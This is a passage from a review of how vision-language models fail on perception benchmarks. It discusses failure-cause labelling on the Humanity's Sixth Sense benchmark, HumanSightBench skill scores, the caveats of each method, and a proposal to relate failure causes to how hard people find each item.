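*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined failures on a much larger scale, using newer models. Its benchmark has 522 questions about photographs and videos, and people can usually answer them without special knowledge. One asks whether a car would fit between two parked cars, and another asks why a man stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly, while GPT-6-Astra, the best of 25 models, averaged 53.6%.

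The researchers sorted 8,573 failures from 24 of the models into 11 causes.

| Category | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misidentified an object, person or role | 19.9% |
| Perception | Misjudged size, distance or fit | 12.2% |
| Perception | Misread which way something faces | 12.0% |
| Perception | Took overlap in the picture for alignment in depth | 9.1% |
| Latent | Missed the decisive cue | 21.3% |
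| Latent | Misread motion or the order of events | 7.9% |
| Latent | Misread a hidden quantity from its visible trace | 7.4% |
| Latent | Misread an intention, feeling or relationship | 4.4% |
| Reasoning | Misjudged a line of sight | 2.6% |
| Reasoning | Used the wrong viewpoint | 1.4% |
| Reasoning | Misjudged a consequence or condition | 1.3% |

Perception (53%) and latent causes (41%) together account for 94%, and reasoning accounts for 5%. In the remaining 0.6%, the model gave no definite answer.

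"Latent" means that the scene implies the information without showing it directly. For example, a camera can't record the tension in a rope, but the rope's sag indicates it. Many people would call it reasoning to infer the tension from the sag, but missing the sag altogether would be a failure of perception. The latent category includes both kinds of mistake, and more than half of it consists of missed cues. Reasoning could account for 5% to 46% of the failures, depending on how one divides the latent category.

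The choice of questions also keeps the reasoning share low. Guo and colleagues excluded questions that need calculation or specialist knowledge. They also excluded questions answerable from a close-up of the relevant part of the picture, so the shares don't apply to visual questions in general.

#### How reliable the labels are

Claude Opus 5 assigned every label after receiving the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The description of this procedure doesn't mention the picture or the model's reasoning. The answers are often short, averaging 40 tokens for GPT-6-Astra.

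One question asks which side of a woman a child would be facing after turning 90 degrees to the right. GPT-6-Astra answered that the child would face her left side, while the reference answer is that the child wouldn't face her at all. The model may have misread which way the child was facing, or read it correctly and turned the child the wrong way, and its one-sentence answer is consistent with both.

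Some answers don't fit any of the causes well. Asked what had caused a pile of debris, GPT-6-Astra answered that it was probably an earthquake, but the reference answer is that the picture doesn't show the cause. This may be overconfidence rather than a mistake about what the picture shows.

Three judges from different companies agreed closely on the benchmark's scoring, with κ above 0.9, but they judged only whether answers were right, not why they were wrong. Guo and colleagues also found that models failing the same question usually failed for the same reason. On questions that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models got the same cause label. This could reflect a common weakness, or the labeller may have inferred the cause from the question and the reference answer, which were the same for every model.

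Better evidence comes from an experiment in which models could use tools to crop and enlarge images or take more frames from a video. Across four pairings of a model with a set of tools, failures fell from 944 to 759. Failures labelled as missed cues fell by 29%, while those labelled as confusing overlap with depth fell by only 1%. Enlarging a picture can reveal a small object but adds no information about depth, so the labels seem to capture a real difference. But the Claude models also used more than 42,000 thinking tokens per question, at least 12 times as many as before, so the improvement can't be attributed to closer looking alone.

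### Where current models' perception stands

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in November 2026 on questions that need as little reasoning and knowledge as possible. Its 2,876 items include reading distorted text, tracing lines, comparing shapes and counting. The researchers included an item only if three adults, who could zoom in and had a limit of 60 seconds, all answered it correctly.

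GPT-6-Astra did best overall, answering 65.6% of the items correctly at least once in three attempts. The next table gives its results on some of the 21 skills.

| Skill | Items | Right at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 84.0% |
| Recognising mirror images | 64 | 79.7% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 78.7% |
| Judging direction from another viewpoint | 108 | 56.5% |
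| Recognising characters | 484 | 53.9% |
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% |

Counting is by far the weakest skill, and no model did better at it. The mirror-image result looks much better than the near-chance mental rotation scores on *LEVANTE-bench*, but the tasks differ and the models there had no such allowance for retries.

Allowing three attempts per item makes a model look more dependable than it is. GPT-6-Astra's score of 65.6% would require a success rate of only 30% per attempt if its chance of success were the same on every item, and 65.6% if it always gave the same answer to an item. The true average must lie between these figures. Retries also help guessers. On an item that asks which of five directions a cartoon fox is looking, someone who guessed independently three times would be right at least once 49% of the time. Four models, including GPT-6-Astra, nevertheless gave the same wrong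 answer in all their attempts.

Su and colleagues removed items that models already answered reliably, so these scores don't measure how often models misread everyday pictures. The scores also don't show that perception caused every failure. One picture contains the misspelled word "cirto", and the same four models wrote "grito", which means "shout" in Spanish. They may have misread the letters, or read them correctly and then fixed the spelling.

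Some of the counting items may not be easy for people either. One requires counting the rings that have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. To finish within the 60-second limit, a person would have to count nearly two rings a second, which is surprising for an item that three people had to solve in that time.

Many of the tasks require little more than looking carefully at a picture, yet the best models still have trouble with some of them while doing well on others. Knowing that a model is good or bad at perception overall is therefore not enough to predict which pictures it will misread.

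### Comparing the methods

The percentages from these studies aren't comparable, because the researchers used different models and tasks and distinguished perception from reasoning in different ways. Their methods also test different things.

| Study | What it can identify | Human results for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether models solve more puzzles after describing each image | None |
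| Yang and colleagues | Failures that a better description or a better reasoner can repair | None |
| Beger and colleagues | Wrong answers given after the model found the pattern | Answers from several people, with rules for the correct ones |
| Guo and colleagues | The most plausible cause, judging from the answer | Apparently one answer, with a confidence rating |
| Su and colleagues | Visual skills on which models still fail | Three correct answers, required for inclusion |

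PARA gives the most direct evidence about single failures, because it changes one part of the process and shows the result. M3IRT instead estimates abilities based on whether models received the image, the text or both. The rules a model states can reveal partial success that PARA would miss, such as when the model finds the pattern but draws the wrong grid. Labelling failures is the easiest method to apply to thousands of answers, but the labels need checking against an intervention on at least a sample of the same items.

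### Adding human difficulty

None of these studies combines a measured cause of failure with how hard people found each item. Researchers could do this by collecting facilities for the items in a PARA test and sorting the failures by facility. The results for a hypothetical model might look like this.

| What recovers the failure | 100 failures on items that 95% of people solve | 100 failures on items that 40% of people solve |
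|---|---|---|
| Only stronger perception | 60 | 20 |
| Only stronger reasoning | 10 | 35 |
| Either | 15 | 25 |
| Neither | 15 | 20 |

Here, failures on items people find easy, which would most surprise a user, come mainly from perception, while failures on harder items more often take better reasoning to fix. If the two columns were alike, human difficulty would not help identify the cause of a failure. The comparison would test the assumption that a model that fails an easy picture puzzle must have misread the picture.

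A single facility value still combines how hard an item is for people to see and how hard it is to reason about. To separate the two, one group could answer a question about the necessary facts after a brief look at the picture, and another could solve the puzzle from a written description of those facts. Researchers could then test whether the items that need stronger perception are the ones people find hard to see. A low score on the written version might not mean that the reasoning is hard, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a grid puzzle becomes far harder for people when it appears as lists of numbers.

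ConceptARC has some of the necessary human data. Beger and colleagues compared average accuracy on its 16 concepts, such as counting or "inside and outside", and found no significant correlation between people and models. With 16 concepts, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant, and averages can hide agreement on individual puzzles. The published counts imply that eight or nine people attempted each puzzle, so the share of people who solve a typical puzzle has a standard error of about 0.15. That is too imprecise to rank puzzles of similar difficulty, but precise enough to divide them roughly into easy and hard.

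The comparison should also account for how people entered their answers. People did best on puzzles that involve removing stray cells from a pattern, solving 89% of them. o3, using text and Python, solved 46.7%, its lowest score on any concept. People had an editing tool with a copy button, which presumably let them start with the given grid and delete a few cells, while o3 had to write out the whole grid. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by letting models edit a copy of the grid too.
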